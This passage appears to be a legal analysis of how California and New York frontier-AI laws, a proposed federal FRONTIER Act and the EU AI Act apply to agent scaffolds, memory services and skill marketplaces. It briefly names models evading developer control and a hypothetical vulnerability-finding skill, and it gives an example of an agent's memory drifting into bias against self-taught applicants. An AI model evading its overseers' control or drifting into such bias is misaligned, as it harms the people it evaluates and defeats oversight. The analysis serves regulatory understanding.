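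California and New York don't define "material modifications". The phrase follows "fine-tuning" and "reinforcement learning", which both change a model's weights, and courts often read a general term at the end of a list as covering the same kind of thing as the items before it. The computing counted in that sentence is the computing used to train a model, and running a trained model to summarise a conversation isn't training. In the notation *y = f(w, c)*, the memory company changes *c* but not *w*. The same is true of automatic prompt and harness improvement, including the self-rewriting harnesses that Wang and colleagues tested.

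There is one textual argument that a new memory modifies the model, but I expect it to fail. Both statutes define an AI model as a "machine-based system" that infers from its input how to generate outputs, and an agent with a harness and a memory fits that description about as well as bare weights do. If the whole agent is the model, a new memory modifies it. However, the statutes define "model weight" separately, as a parameter "in a frontier model", and they require a foundation model to have been trained on a broad data set, which makes sense for weights but hardly at all for a harness.

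Soft prompts are a closer case. A developer trains a short series of numerical vectors, puts them in front of the user's text, and leaves the original weights frozen. Although the vectors sit in the context, they are adjusted through training and help determine the output, so they meet most of the statutory definition of a weight. A scaffold author who does this is in practice fine-tuning and should count the operations, though the number will nearly always be tiny.

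### Clauses that mention other software or other people

Both statutes use "deploy" to mean letting outsiders use, change or copy a frontier model, or combine it with other software. Harness authors combine models with other software, but the duties that go with deployment fall on frontier developers. Someone who offers a frontier model inside a product but has never trained one does not have to file a report.

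The clause matters more for the upstream developer. The developer's catastrophic risks include risks from deployment, which covers release to people who will add scaffolds. The developer therefore has to consider third-party scaffolds, and a large frontier developer that assessed its model only as a bare chatbot would have a hard time defending the assessment.

A catastrophic risk, in these laws, is a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will contribute materially to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, in one incident. The model must also be doing one of a few things:

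- giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon;
- carrying out a cyberattack, or what would be murder, assault, extortion or theft by a human, with no meaningful human oversight;
- evading the control of its developer or user.

A criminal could use the skill publisher's network-checking skill in an attack. If the criminal supervises each step, the attack falls outside the second item of the definition, and the first item doesn't mention cyber weapons. The attack may fall inside the second item if the criminal starts the agent and leaves it unsupervised, even if the skill and the damage are the same.

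The definition also excludes harm that a frontier model caused in combination with other software, if the model "did not materially contribute to the harm". Neither statute has a method for deciding that, but the uplift test from the previous section could supply evidence. An evaluator would run the skill with the frontier model and then with a much weaker one. Suppose the frontier model finds 45% of the holes. If the weaker model finds 43%, the skill accounts for nearly all of the result, and the frontier model's developer has a good case for the exclusion. If the weaker model finds 5%, the developer has no case, even though the skill may also have contributed materially.

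When the exclusion does apply, the harm falls outside these statutes, and responsibility doesn't pass to the skill publisher. Coverage is therefore weakest when a scaffold supplies almost all of a dangerous capability, because the developer is excused and the scaffold's author was never covered.

Another exclusion covers information that a frontier model outputs if a similar version is publicly available from a source other than a foundation model. If a person has published a skill with detailed instructions on a marketplace, a model that repeats them adds no catastrophic risk in the legal sense. If an agent wrote the skill, the exclusion arguably does not apply, because the source was a foundation model. Marketplaces rarely record whether a person or an agent wrote a skill. The exclusion applies only to information, so the definition of catastrophic risk still covers an agent that acts on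 the instructions.

New York's §1427(3) preserves a large frontier developer's right to assert that "another person, entity, or factor" may be responsible for an alleged harm, and a scaffold author is an obvious one to name. The clause doesn't establish that the author is responsible or create any claim against them, and the Act gives private parties no right to sue. A developer could use the clause in lawsuits under other laws, but would probably have raised the same defence there anyway. A scaffold author can still argue that the developer is responsible, because §1424 leaves existing legal rights and remedies unchanged.

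§1428(5) is more worrying on a first reading. It lets New York's new AI office levy penalties if "any person develops, deploys, or operates a large frontier model" in the state without a current disclosure statement. The penalty is $1,000 a day, or $365,000 a year, plus any assessment owed. The Act doesn't define "large frontier model". If one of the harness company's servers were in New York, the company would be operating a model there.

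The rest of the sentence probably excludes harness companies. The missing statement has to be one "required by this section", and the section requires statements only from large frontier developers. A harness company has nothing to file and owes no assessment. "Large frontier model" is most likely a drafting error for a large frontier developer's model. A scaffold author who wants certainty could ask the office to confirm this in a rule.

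The wording survived into law. The Assembly printed the amendment as A. 9449. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California* identifies it as Senate Bill S8828 and uses the same terms, "any person" and "large frontier model", to describe the penalty. The article doesn't mention §1427(3), so a party whose case depends on that clause should read it in S8828 as signed.

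### When a frontier developer buys a scaffold company

In 2026, SpaceX, whose AI unit trains the Grok models, bought Cursor, which makes a coding agent. If Grok's training used more than 10^26 operations, as seems very likely, Cursor is now an affiliate of a frontier developer, because the state laws define an affiliate as a person who controls, is controlled by, or shares common control with another.

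The definition of a large frontier developer counts affiliates' revenue together, but being an affiliate doesn't make a subsidiary a frontier developer. Cursor's sales count toward a $500 million total that the group presumably passed long ago, but whether Cursor itself has duties still depends on what it trained.

The clause has more effect on a scaffold company that has trained a frontier model itself. One that used 1.2×10^26 operations and earned $300 million last year is an ordinary frontier developer on its own. If a group with $10 billion in revenue buys it, it becomes a large frontier developer. The statutes don't settle when, because the revenue test covers the preceding calendar year and doesn't specify whether the revenue of a parent that bought the company in June counts for the year before the purchase.

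The affiliate clause does not add together the computing that affiliates use. Suppose one subsidiary trains a base model with 6×10^25 operations and its sister company uses another 5×10^25 on reinforcement learning. On the own-compute reading, neither is a frontier developer in California. In New York, however, two subsidiaries that follow one parent's plan look very much like a group acting in concert.

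Buying Cursor changes SpaceX's paperwork. If SpaceX offers Grok through Cursor's agent, it is deploying its own frontier model in a scaffold it controls, and its risk assessment should cover the combination. If it gives Cursor's engineers an unreleased model, that may count as internal use, because a subsidiary is hardly a "third party". In that case, New York requires SpaceX to send regular summaries of its assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use. Other developers remain responsible for their own models when Cursor's customers choose them.

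Looser connections have little effect. OpenAI's ties to the OpenClaw Foundation may or may not amount to control, since the statutes don't define the word. Even if the ties do, the only effect would be to add the foundation's small income to OpenAI's total.

### The federal bills

The main federal proposal is H.R. 9925, the *FRONTIER Act*, which Jay Obernolte (R-California) and Lori Trahan (D-Massachusetts) introduced in the U.S. House of Representatives on 23 July 2026. It keeps the 10^26 threshold and has three tiers. The two upper tiers depend on the combined finances of a developer and its affiliates over the preceding 36 months.

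| Tier | Revenue | AI development spending | Main duties added |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frontier developer | Any | Any | Transparency and incident reports |
| Large | Over $50 million | At least $1 billion | Published framework, annual compliance audit, registration |
| Very large | Over $5 billion | At least $10 billion | Continuing assessment by a licensed verification organisation |

The spending test would change how some companies are classified. A software company with $600 million in yearly revenue and $200 million in AI spending over three years, if it counted as a frontier developer, would be a large one in the three states and an ordinary one under the bill. For a young laboratory with $60 million in revenue and $1 billion in spending, the classifications would be reversed.

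Four of the five example parties fall outside the bill, as they do under the state laws. Saxena (2026), in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*, reported that companies that only use other platforms' AI tools "would carry the lightest requirements", but the introduced text gives them no regular duties.

The harness company has more reason to worry about the bill than about New York's law. The bill defines a frontier developer as an entity that has trained a frontier model "using a quantity of computing power" that meets the specification. Like the Illinois summary, it omits the words about what the person used, which favours the combined reading. The civil penalty for breaking the transparency rules applies to every frontier developer, at up to $1 million per violation per day. A harness company that used 10^23 operations to fine-tune an open model trained with 3×10^26 could face the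 same daily maximum as the laboratory that trained the original model.

The bill also treats memory and other added features differently from the state laws. The states count computing used for "material modifications", while the bill counts computing used for a "substantial modification", which it defines as a significant change in how a model is *deployed* that calls for a new risk assessment. One of its examples is "adding a new feature". A frontier developer that gave its model a long-term memory could therefore have to publish a new transparency report, and, read literally, the bill might count the computing used for the feature toward the threshold. An independent memory company would still have no such duty, because the duty belongs to "the frontier developer of such model" and the memory company trained no model. A new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security would have to write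 the criteria for substantial modifications within 180 days of enactment, and scaffold authors would have good reason to comment on them.

The bill could bind people who never trained a model. The Secretary of Commerce could order the suspension or restriction of a frontier model that presents an imminent catastrophic risk, including its use through "particular means or channels of access". The order would bind the developer, its affiliates, and anyone else who knows of the order and "acts in concert or participation" with them in the restricted activity. Suppose an order stopped a developer from offering a model to autonomous agents. If the harness company had received notice and kept a connection open with the developer's help, it could face penalties of up to $10 million per violation per day, and a wilful violation could bring up to ten years in prison. The maintainer is less exposed,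 since users run the harness at home and the maintainer has no part in the developer's deployment.

An order would also cover modified versions of the model, including fine-tuned ones, and later models trained in substantial part on its outputs. The harness company fine-tunes an open-weight model and trains on records of its agent's work, so its product could come under an order against another developer's model. The order would bind the company itself only if it was acting in concert with that developer.

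(The bill's definition of an affiliate has a flaw that matters for a company like Cursor. It describes entities that control one another "through an intermediary" and omits direct control, which the state laws include. Read literally, a wholly owned subsidiary with nothing between it and its parent isn't an affiliate. Nobody can have intended this.)

For a scaffold author, the bill's treatment of state law may matter as much as its duties. The July text would bar states from imposing new substantive obligations on AI developers in catastrophic-risk transparency, outside auditing and incident reporting. The *Section-by-Section Summary* from Rep. Lori Trahan's office acknowledges that the sponsors were aiming at the California, New York and Illinois laws. But the bar would protect any entity that "builds, designs, codes, produces, trains, or owns" an AI model at any scale, a much wider class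 than frontier developers. The harness company would be in that class even if its model was far below 10^26, so no state could require it to report on catastrophic risk, and the federal bill wouldn't either.

A scaffold author that has no model isn't in the protected class, so a state could still pass a law on skill marketplaces or memory services. That would be open to arguments about where the model ends and the software begins. Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026) raises a similar doubt about what happens to the bill's exceptions if courts read "developer" broadly.

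Trahan changed her proposal on 19 November. Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026) reports that her updated summary replaces the bar with "floor preemption", under which state laws more protective than the federal one would survive. As of 29 November she had not released the full text. Under a floor, a state could presumably go beyond the federal Act and cover the harness company, or any scaffold author, and disputes would be over which laws count as more protective.

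The FRONTIER Act came out of a broader House draft, the Great American AI Act, which Obernolte and Trahan published in June. According to Saxena, one title of that draft would preempt state laws on how developers build models, but not state rules on how people use AI. The preemption would last three years unless Congress renewed it. Most laws about scaffolds would concern use, so this version would probably leave them in place too. Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* lists whistleblower protections in the June draft, but the July bill has none.

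Neither bill is close to becoming law. In September, Obernolte said he hoped for a committee hearing in November and a possible floor vote in December. Any bill that hasn't passed when this Congress ends in early January 2027 has to start again. Democrats will then control both chambers, according to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026). Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026) expects pressure for frontier model legislation but calls its scope and timing uncertain, because a Republican president would still have to sign it. A scaffold author should therefore plan around the state laws.

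### How the scope could widen

California has the most direct mechanism for changing who its law covers. Starting in 2027, its Department of Technology will review the definitions of frontier model, frontier developer and large frontier developer every year and recommend changes to the Legislature. The department could propose counting computing differently, clarifying whether a fine-tuner inherits the base model's total, or covering people who add a lot of capability without training. The Legislature would have to pass any change, so scaffold authors would have many months of warning.

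In New York, the AI office will publish a yearly report from January 2028 that may recommend amendments. It can also make rules now, and §1429 lets it consider "additional reporting or publication requirements" that would help safety and transparency. The section doesn't specify who would do the reporting, and the Act's scope clause refers to frontier models developed, deployed or operated in New York without mentioning developers. An ambitious office might try to collect information from companies that operate agents on frontier models. A court would probably ask whether the Legislature had delegated the choice of whom to regulate, since every duty in the Act falls on a frontier developer. The office is much more likely to make rules that clarify "large frontier model" or how computing power is counted.

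Illinois's agency will start recommending updates in 2029.

The federal bill, by contrast, would let the Under Secretary raise the thresholds for computing, revenue and spending, taking account of progress in algorithms and hardware, but not lower them. If better training methods or scaffolds let a model trained with 5×10^25 operations do what once took 10^26, Congress would have to pass another Act to cover that model.

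## Checking a scaffold author against the EU AI Act

The EU AI Act can bind a scaffold author who has never trained a model, because it has separate rules for general-purpose AI models and for AI systems. The model rules apply to whoever developed the model, while the system rules apply mainly to whoever supplies the finished product under their own name. An agent built on another company's model therefore involves both a regulated model and a regulated system, often with a different company responsible for each (Nannini, Smith et al., *AI Agents Under EU Law*, 2026).

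The Act has no special category for agents. According to the European Commission's *How are AI agents addressed within the AI Act?*, an agent typically contains a general-purpose model and counts as an AI system because it usually has an interface.

A general-purpose AI model "displays significant generality", performs a wide range of tasks competently and can go into many kinds of product. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) give a rough test, which a model meets if its training took more than 10^23 operations and it can generate language, or images or video from text. The Act presumes that a model trained with more than 10^25 operations poses "systemic risk", which brings further duties.

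The provider of a model or system is the person or body that develops it, or has it developed, and places it on the EU market under its own name. It doesn't matter where the provider is based or whether it charges. But placing something on the market means supplying it "in the course of a commercial activity", so a volunteer may not count as a provider.

### When further training makes a company a model provider

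Of the five example parties, only the harness company, which post-trains a model, has a real question to answer under the model rules. The Commission's 2025 guidelines treat a company that modifies someone else's model as the provider of the new version only if it significantly changes the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. Their practical test compares computing. If the original training took *C* operations and the modification took *M*, the modifier becomes a provider when

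*M* > *C* / 3

If an open-weight model took 5×10^25 operations to train, the threshold is one third of that, or about 1.7×10^25. The harness company used 10^23 operations, or 0.6% of the threshold. With the 64 chips from the earlier example, the company would need more than eight years to reach the threshold.

Because the EU threshold is relative, the results differ from the American ones in both directions. A student who fine-tunes an open model trained with more than 10^26 operations might be a frontier developer on the combined reading of California's law, but doesn't become a model provider in the EU. A company that adds 5×10^25 operations of reinforcement learning to another firm's 6×10^25-operation model is well past the one-third threshold and does become a provider, without any dispute over whose computing counts.

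Developers often don't publish how much computing power they used. If the modifier can't be expected to know the figure and can't estimate it, the guidelines use a fixed threshold instead.

| What the modifier knows about the original | Threshold for *M* | The harness company's 10^23 |
|---|---|---|
| Training took 5×10^25 operations | 1.7×10^25 | 0.6% of the threshold |
| Compute unknown, model has systemic risk | 3.3×10^24 | 3% |
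| Compute unknown, model has no systemic risk | 3.3×10^22 | 300% |

The last row has the odd result that a harness company can become a model provider just because it doesn't know how much compute the original model took. If the original model took 6×10^24 operations, a company that knows this can use up to 2×10^24 operations without becoming a provider, while one that doesn't know it becomes a provider at 3.3×10^22.

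A very rough estimate of *C* can be enough to show that the company used less than a third of it. For a dense language model, which uses all its parameters for every token, the guidelines suggest *C* ≈ 6*PD*, where *P* is the number of parameters and *D* the number of training tokens. Anyone can count the parameters of an open-weight model. If there are 70 billion, the company's 10^23 operations would exceed a third of *C* only if the developer had trained the model on fewer than about 700 billion tokens. The Commission's examples of language models with under four billion parameters were trained on at least 3.3 trillion.

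The company also trains on records of its own agent's work, which took compute to produce. Under the guidelines, operations spent generating non-public synthetic training data count toward the total for a model with systemic risk. It is unclear whether records of paid customer work are "synthetic data", but including them makes little difference here. If the records hold 200 billion tokens at 10^12 operations each, they add 2×10^23 operations, and the total is still under 2% of the threshold for the 5×10^25 model.

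A modifier that passes the one-third threshold has limited duties if the model has no systemic risk. It must document its changes, publish a summary of the data it added and have a copyright policy for that data. A company based outside the EU must also appoint a representative in the EU. If the original model has systemic risk, the modifier takes on all the systemic-risk duties for the new version and must notify the Commission. The guidelines aren't binding, and Nannini and colleagues report criticism that the one-third rule covers some modifications it shouldn't and misses some it should. The Commission still bases its enforcement on the rule, and it has been able to fine model providers since August 2026.

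Memory entries and skills cannot meet the test. For an ordinary model, the guidelines define training compute as the operations "directly contributing to parameter updates". Storing an entry or installing a skill updates no parameters, so *M* is zero, which is below a third of any *C*. For models with systemic risk, the count is broader but still covers only work to enhance the model before deployment, and memory accumulates afterwards.

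The definition matters more here than the arithmetic. The memory company uses 5×10^22 operations a month to run a model over customers' histories. If those operations counted, it would take 28 years to reach the threshold for the 5×10^25 model, but only 20 days to reach the lowest threshold in the table.

A scaffold author who trains nothing can still become a model provider in one unusual case. If a developer outside the EU clearly excludes use of its model in the EU, and a harness company builds that model into a product and sells the product there anyway, the guidelines treat the harness company as the model's provider. Anyone who bundles a model into a product therefore has reason to check its licence for a territorial exclusion.

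### When a harness is an AI system, a component or neither

Under the Act's definition, an AI system "infers, from the input it receives, how to generate outputs" such as content or decisions. The model, not the harness, does the inferring, so whether a harness meets the definition depends on what else its author supplies.

The harness company sells a complete agent under its own name, running on its own servers with its own version of a model. The agent is an AI system on the market, and the company is its provider. A company that distributes someone else's harness together with a model is also a provider if it does so commercially and under its own name. Nvidia's one-command installation of OpenClaw with Nvidia's models looks like such a case.

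The maintainer supplies code without a model, and each user adds one. The better view is that the code is a component, which becomes part of an AI system when somebody connects a model. A firm that does so and uses the result at work, or sells it, has put the system together and is the natural provider. The opposite argument is strongest for a harness that guides the user through connecting to a default model and is ready to work two minutes later. An authority might reasonably treat such a harness as an AI system, because its author designed the agent's whole behaviour and left out one replaceable part, perhaps to save the user a larger download.

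Even then, the maintainer would not have placed anything on the market unless they supplied it as part of a commercial activity. Under the Blue Guide, the Commission's notice on EU product rules, whether an activity is commercial depends on factors such as how regular the supply is and what the supplier intends, and occasional supplies by hobbyists and charities are in principle excluded. Monthly releases to thousands of business users might not count as occasional, even from a volunteer project. The Act also covers "putting into service", which includes supplying a system directly to an organisation for first use, and its definition of that term doesn't mention commercial activity. The maintainer is probably outside the rules for AI systems, but more because the scaffold has no model than because it earns no income.

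Some harnesses and skills are neither AI systems nor, in any useful sense, components of one on the market. *Frequently Asked Questions*, from the German regulator Bundesnetzagentur, notes that the Act doesn't cover private use, so a person who writes a harness and uses it only at home falls outside it. A skill in a registry becomes a component only when someone builds it into an agent. The nearest official guidance favours the marketplace operator that hosts skills, because the Commission treats a developer who uploads a model to someone else's repository as the provider. If the registry also offered complete agents, its operator might be a distributor of AI systems, which has duties of its own when those systems are high-risk.

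The memory company's service is probably an AI system itself, because it infers and produces content when it uses a rented model to condense conversations and choose what an agent will read. The service is also a component of every customer's agent. The company has more duties as a supplier of that component than it has for its own system, because customers may use their agents for things the company never planned for.

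### When a general-purpose agent is high-risk

Most of the Act's system duties apply only to high-risk systems. A system can be high-risk if it is a product that EU law already regulates, such as a medical device or a machine, or a safety component of one, and that law requires a third party to assess the product. It can also be high-risk if it is intended for a use listed in Annex III, such as recruitment, worker evaluation, exam grading, credit scoring, critical infrastructure or law enforcement.

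Neither way of becoming high-risk depends on capability. The network-checking skill wouldn't make an agent high-risk however much it helped, because Annex III doesn't list breaking into ordinary company networks. A skill that ranks job applicants could, even if it ranked them badly. *The EU AI Act and the new rules for building AI agents*, from AAIF, the foundation that now controls the Agent Skills standard, says that a powerful model doesn't make an agent high-risk either.

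An agent that can do almost anything is hard to classify. "Intended purpose" means the use that the provider describes in its instructions, sales materials and technical documents. The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) treat a general-purpose system as high-risk if the provider presents it as broadly applicable and doesn't consistently limit it or exclude high-risk uses, because its intended purpose then includes those uses. Excluding them in the terms of service isn't enough if the examples or marketing contradict the exclusion.

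Under the draft, the harness company has a high-risk system if it advertises "an agent for anything your team does on a computer", even if clause 14 of its terms bans hiring decisions. It probably doesn't have one if it sells a coding agent, shows only coding examples, and excludes hiring, credit and the other listed uses in its manual, contracts and sales materials.

A coding agent can fall under Annex III in less obvious ways, though. A customer may want it to grade applicants' programming tests, or to review employees' code and score their performance, and both are employment uses. If the company adds a button for either one, the company itself has changed the agent's intended purpose.

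According to Wilson Sonsini's *Draft Guidelines Clarify Which AI Systems Are High-Risk Under EU AI Act* (2026), the draft doesn't treat foreseeable misuse as part of a system's intended purpose. So if a provider clearly and consistently excludes grading applicants, a customer who does it anyway doesn't make the original product high-risk. Foreseeable misuse does count against a provider that set no clear limits.

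The law firm Arthur Cox reads the draft guidelines as saying that keeping a person in the loop doesn't remove high-risk status. Article 6(3) of the Act exempts some Annex III systems from that status if they do only a narrow procedural or preparatory task and don't significantly influence decisions, but never if they profile people. Osborne Clarke's *European Commission publishes draft AI Act guidelines on high-risk classification* (2026) warns that this exception may be narrower than many providers expect and that it carries its own obligations.

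A provider also cannot avoid the rules by splitting an agent into pieces. Pinsent Masons quotes a lawyer who reads the Act as classifying components that jointly influence a decision as a single system. On that reading, if one agent summarises CVs, a memory service retrieves how earlier candidates did and a third program ranks the applicants, the whole arrangement is high-risk.

### How Article 25 moves the duties

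Under Article 25(1), a distributor, deployer or other third party becomes the provider of a high-risk system if it does one of three things:

- puts its own name on a high-risk system that is already on the market;
- substantially modifies a high-risk system, so that it remains high-risk;
- changes the intended purpose of a system that wasn't high-risk, so that it becomes high-risk.

The last item matters most for scaffold authors, because it requires no technical change to the model or the original product. Schnurr (2026), in *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act*, gives the example of a company that licenses a general chat system and builds a recruiting tool on it. The tool sends a job description and CVs through a prompt template and gets back a ranked shortlist. The company becomes the provider of a high-risk system, although the tool is little more than a skill with a script. Writing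 prompt text can therefore make someone a high-risk system provider, even though it could never make them a model provider.

Suppose the skill publisher uploads a second skill, "rank job applicants", and a retailer installs it in a general-purpose agent. The retailer is the stronger candidate for provider of a high-risk system under Article 25, because it chose the agent, connected it to real CVs and began using it for hiring, while the publisher modified no particular system. The publisher's position would change if it distributed a ready-made recruiting agent with the skill inside. Even if it didn't, an authority could argue that the article's broad phrase "other third party" covers the publisher of a skill whose only purpose is on the Annex III list.

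Under Article 25(2), as amended this year by the EU's Digital Omnibus, the original provider must still help the new provider with technical documentation, information on known limitations and failure modes, and targeted access for testing. Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt (2026) note in *Regulating AI Agents* that this duty doesn't apply if the original provider "clearly specified" that nobody should turn its system into a high-risk one. A careful exclusion therefore helps the harness company both in classifying its own product and if a customer ignores the exclusion.

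Article 25(4) covers suppliers who never become providers. Anyone who supplies tools, services, components or processes for a high-risk system must agree in writing with the system's provider on the information, technical access and other help the provider needs to comply. This will be the Act's main effect on the memory company. If a hiring-software firm uses the company's service to store interview notes, the agreement might cover which model writes the summaries, how retrieval ranks entries, how the firm can see what the agent read before each decision, and how much notice the firm gets before any of this changes.

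The memory company may not know that the firm is in the hiring business. It could forbid high-risk uses in its contracts, but the "clearly specified" exception is in Article 25(2), and Article 25(4) has no equivalent. The ban would give the company grounds to end the contract, but it might not be a complete defence.

### What the open-source exemptions cover

Article 2(12) exempts AI systems released under free and open-source licences from the Act, unless someone places them on the market or puts them into service as high-risk systems, or they fall under Article 5 or Article 50. Article 5 prohibits certain practices, such as harmful manipulation. Article 50 sets transparency requirements, such as telling people they are dealing with an AI system.

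The open-source exemption does little for agent authors. An agent that chats with its user or messages strangers falls under Article 50 because it interacts with people, and the exemption doesn't cover Article 50 systems. It doesn't cover high-risk systems either, and under the draft guidelines an agent is high-risk if its author calls it suitable for everything, as open-source projects often do. The systems that remain exempt would have had almost no obligations anyway.

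Article 25(4) has a more useful exemption. The duty to make written agreements doesn't apply to third parties who offer tools, services, processes or components, other than general-purpose models, to the public under a free and open-source licence. If a hospital supplier builds the maintainer's harness into a medical device, the maintainer doesn't have to negotiate with the supplier or answer its questions. The supplier alone has to document the code, even though it didn't write it.

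Both exemptions require a real open-source licence, and a skill uploaded with no licence isn't open source just because anyone can read it. Under Recital 103 of the Act, the exemptions also don't cover components whose makers charge for them or "otherwise" monetise them, including through paid support or a related software platform. Putting the code in an open repository doesn't count as monetising it.

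That may affect companies that give away a framework and sell a service around it, as LangChain does with LangGraph. LangChain would argue that the free package is complete without the paid service. An authority would reply that the service is "related to" the package and that the company profits from both. The recital's wording favours the authority, although a recital only guides interpretation. The OpenClaw Foundation's reliance on donations looks much safer.

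| Party | Provider of a model? | Provider of an AI system? | Written agreements under Article 25(4)? |
|---|---|---|---|
| The maintainer | No | Probably not | No, open-source exemption |
| The memory company | No | Probably | Yes, with customers that build high-risk systems |
| The skill publisher | No | No, unless it ships a finished agent | No, if the skill has an open licence |
| The marketplace operator | No | No | Unlikely |
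| The harness company | Only if the original compute is unknown and it makes no estimate | Yes | Yes, with its own suppliers if its agent is high-risk |

### What a high-risk provider owes, and from when

Suppose the harness company launches a version that grades applicants' programming tests. As provider, the company must manage risks throughout the product's life, control data quality, keep technical documentation and logs, give deployers proper instructions, design the system so that people can oversee it, and ensure suitable accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity. It also needs a quality management system, a conformity assessment before launch and monitoring afterwards. For most Annex III uses, the provider does the conformity assessment itself.

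Some of these requirements fit agents badly. Gardhouse and colleagues object that accuracy presupposes a standard of correctness, which many agent tasks don't have. Grading a programming test has a partial standard, since the submitted code either passes the tests or doesn't, but whether the code is maintainable is a judgement. Nannini and colleagues stress limits on the agent's permissions that operate outside the model, which in a harness means code that refuses a tool call rather than an instruction in the prompt. An agent that grades tests doesn't need to send email, so the harness shouldn't give it an email tool.

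The Omnibus postponed the duties for Annex III uses from August 2026 to 2 December 2027, and those for regulated products from August 2027 to 2 August 2028. Under the draft guidelines, if a high-risk system was on the market before a cut-off date, the duties apply only once its design changes significantly. The draft gives 2 August 2026 as that date, from the Act as first passed, so anyone relying on it should check the Omnibus text. This relief will rarely last long for a harness with monthly releases.

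Authors below the high-risk line already have some duties. Article 5 applies now, and so, since August 2026, does the basic transparency rule in Article 50. The harness company has to build its agent so that people know they are dealing with AI. A deployer has separate duties if it publishes deepfakes, for example, or uses emotion recognition. (EU product liability and the Cyber Resilience Act, a law on the security of software products, can apply whatever the risk class.)

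### Whether learning through memory is a "substantial modification"

A substantial modification is a change to a system after release that the provider didn't foresee in its conformity assessment and that either affects the system's compliance with the high-risk requirements or alters its assessed purpose. It triggers a new assessment, and if someone other than the provider makes the change, that person becomes the provider.

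First, ordinary agents can't undergo a substantial modification in this sense because, as Schnurr points out, general-purpose systems usually have no initial assessment to measure the change against. For an everyday coding agent that remembers its user's habits, the only question is whether its intended purpose has changed.

For a high-risk agent, the rules also cover memory. The Act's definition of an AI system allows for "adaptiveness after deployment", which Nannini and colleagues read as including accumulated memory. New entries can therefore change the system even though they never change the model. But under Article 43(4), if a system continues to learn, changes that the provider determined in advance and documented in the initial assessment are not substantial modifications. Whether new memory entries fall under this exception depends on how well the provider planned for them.

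Suppose the test-grading agent stores each customer's marking preferences, and the company's documentation describes this. Every month the company loads each customer's memory into a test copy of the agent, has it grade the same 1,000 sample submissions, and compares its marks with those of human graders. The company has declared that agreement will stay above 88%. For one customer, agreement over three months was 91%, 90% and 89%, which is within the plan. But during the third month the agent stored a note that self-taught applicants "usually need more supervision", and the gap between its marks for self-taught applicants and for graduates with equally good work has grown from 2 points to 9.

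That entry is probably a substantial modification, because nobody planned for it and it affects the company's compliance with the requirements on risk and bias, even though overall accuracy stayed within its range. It is less clear who made the modification. The customer's reviewers wrote the comments that the agent condensed into the note, but they didn't intend to modify anything. The company designed a memory that could store opinions about groups of people, so responsibility most naturally stays with the company.

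Nannini and colleagues conclude that high-risk agents whose behaviour drifts untraceably can't currently meet the Act's requirements. Changes made through memory are easier to trace than changes made through retraining, because each entry is readable text, and the provider can record when it appeared, test the agent with and without it, and delete it. That advantage disappears if the memory service overwrites old entries without keeping a history, but the company running it could easily keep one.

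Customers can also modify a system deliberately. Schnurr describes a retailer that buys a system for screening outside applicants, then feeds it performance reviews and attendance records to decide promotions, and adds analysis of candidates' videos. If the original assessment didn't anticipate these changes, they are likely to be substantial and to make the retailer the provider. Loading the same reviews into the agent's memory should have the same result, because the legal test concerns compliance and purpose, not how the data is stored.

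A harder problem arises when no single system changes much. In another of Schnurr's examples, a hospital chains together systems from different vendors. The first vendor improves its system's risk score in a planned update, and a later system that relies on the score performs worse though nobody changed it. A memory service can cause the same problem for hundreds of customers at once. If the memory company changes how it ranks entries, every agent using the service reads different text. Customers can't plan for a change they don't hear about, so notice of changes belongs in the written agreement.

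### Where the 2026 analyses differ

Nannini, Schnurr and Gardhouse all place agents within the Act's existing definitions, and none thinks calling something an agent changes its legal classification. They disagree about how well the resulting rules work.

Nannini and colleagues are the most practical. They argue that the legislature deliberately chose technology-neutral definitions, and that the provider's first task is to list what the agent does, which data and systems it touches and whom it affects. Gardhouse and colleagues think the problem goes deeper, because the Act assumes products with clear boundaries, stable risks and well-defined roles, and agents break all of these assumptions. The example parties give some support to both views. From a list of actions, the harness company could tell quite reliably that grading applicants is high-risk, but it could not tell who is responsible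 for a note that an agent wrote to itself in a memory run by another company.

They also differ on general-purpose agents. In April, before the draft guidelines came out, Nannini and colleagues told platform operators either to exclude high-risk uses by contract and by technical means or to design for the strictest tier they could foresee. Gardhouse and colleagues welcome the draft for adding "much-needed clarity". Schnurr worries that too much will count as high-risk, so that an employer becomes a high-risk provider when an office worker summarises a CV with a general assistant. Corporate members including Apple and Microsoft support the series in which his paper appeared, and they would benefit from a higher threshold for high-risk status. His worry is still sound, because an employer that has to treat every general assistant as a recruiting system will learn little about which ones influence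 hiring.

Schnurr also identifies a gap that the others mostly don't address. An agent with broad access to a company's systems might start doing high-risk work that nobody assigned to it, but Article 25 applies to a person who changed the purpose. *A pragmatic approach to regulating AI agents*, by Hacker and Holweg, proposes shifting oversight toward the orchestration layer, where agents plan and interact. In practice that layer is the harness, so the proposal would make scaffold authors much more central to the rules.

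The Commission hasn't gone that far. It calls its own views on agents "only preliminary" and has put out a tender for technical help that includes evaluating their safety and security. Its consultation on the draft high-risk guidelines closed on 23 July 2026, according to its *Guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems*. *Supporting the implementation of the AI Act with clear guidelines* lists separate planned documents on responsibilities along the value chain and on substantial modification. Those two would help the skill publisher and the memory company most, because Article 25 leaves open who changes an agent's purpose when one person writes a skill and another installs it.

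Neither document is likely to cover the network-checking skill. Gardhouse and colleagues find that the Act contains relatively little on malicious misuse of agents, and that the stronger measures are in the Commission-backed code of practice for general-purpose models, which is addressed to model providers.

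## Obligations that arrive through the model supplier

Frontier AI laws may affect even scaffold authors they don't cover, because many agents run on a model that a covered developer sells access to. The developer (a "lab" in this section) has to manage the risks its model creates in other people's software. It does so with filters, identity checks and contract terms, and the author has to accept these or find another model.

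### What labs commit to test

In its safety framework, a lab sets the levels of dangerous capability at which it will add safeguards. If the lab tests its model only in a weak harness, it may never notice that the model has reached one of those levels. The safety and security chapter of the EU's Code of Practice contains similar commitments, and labs can sign the Code to help show that they meet the AI Act's duties for systemic-risk models.

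| Document | Scaffold used in tests | Allowance for later improvement | What prompts a new assessment |
|---|---|---|---|
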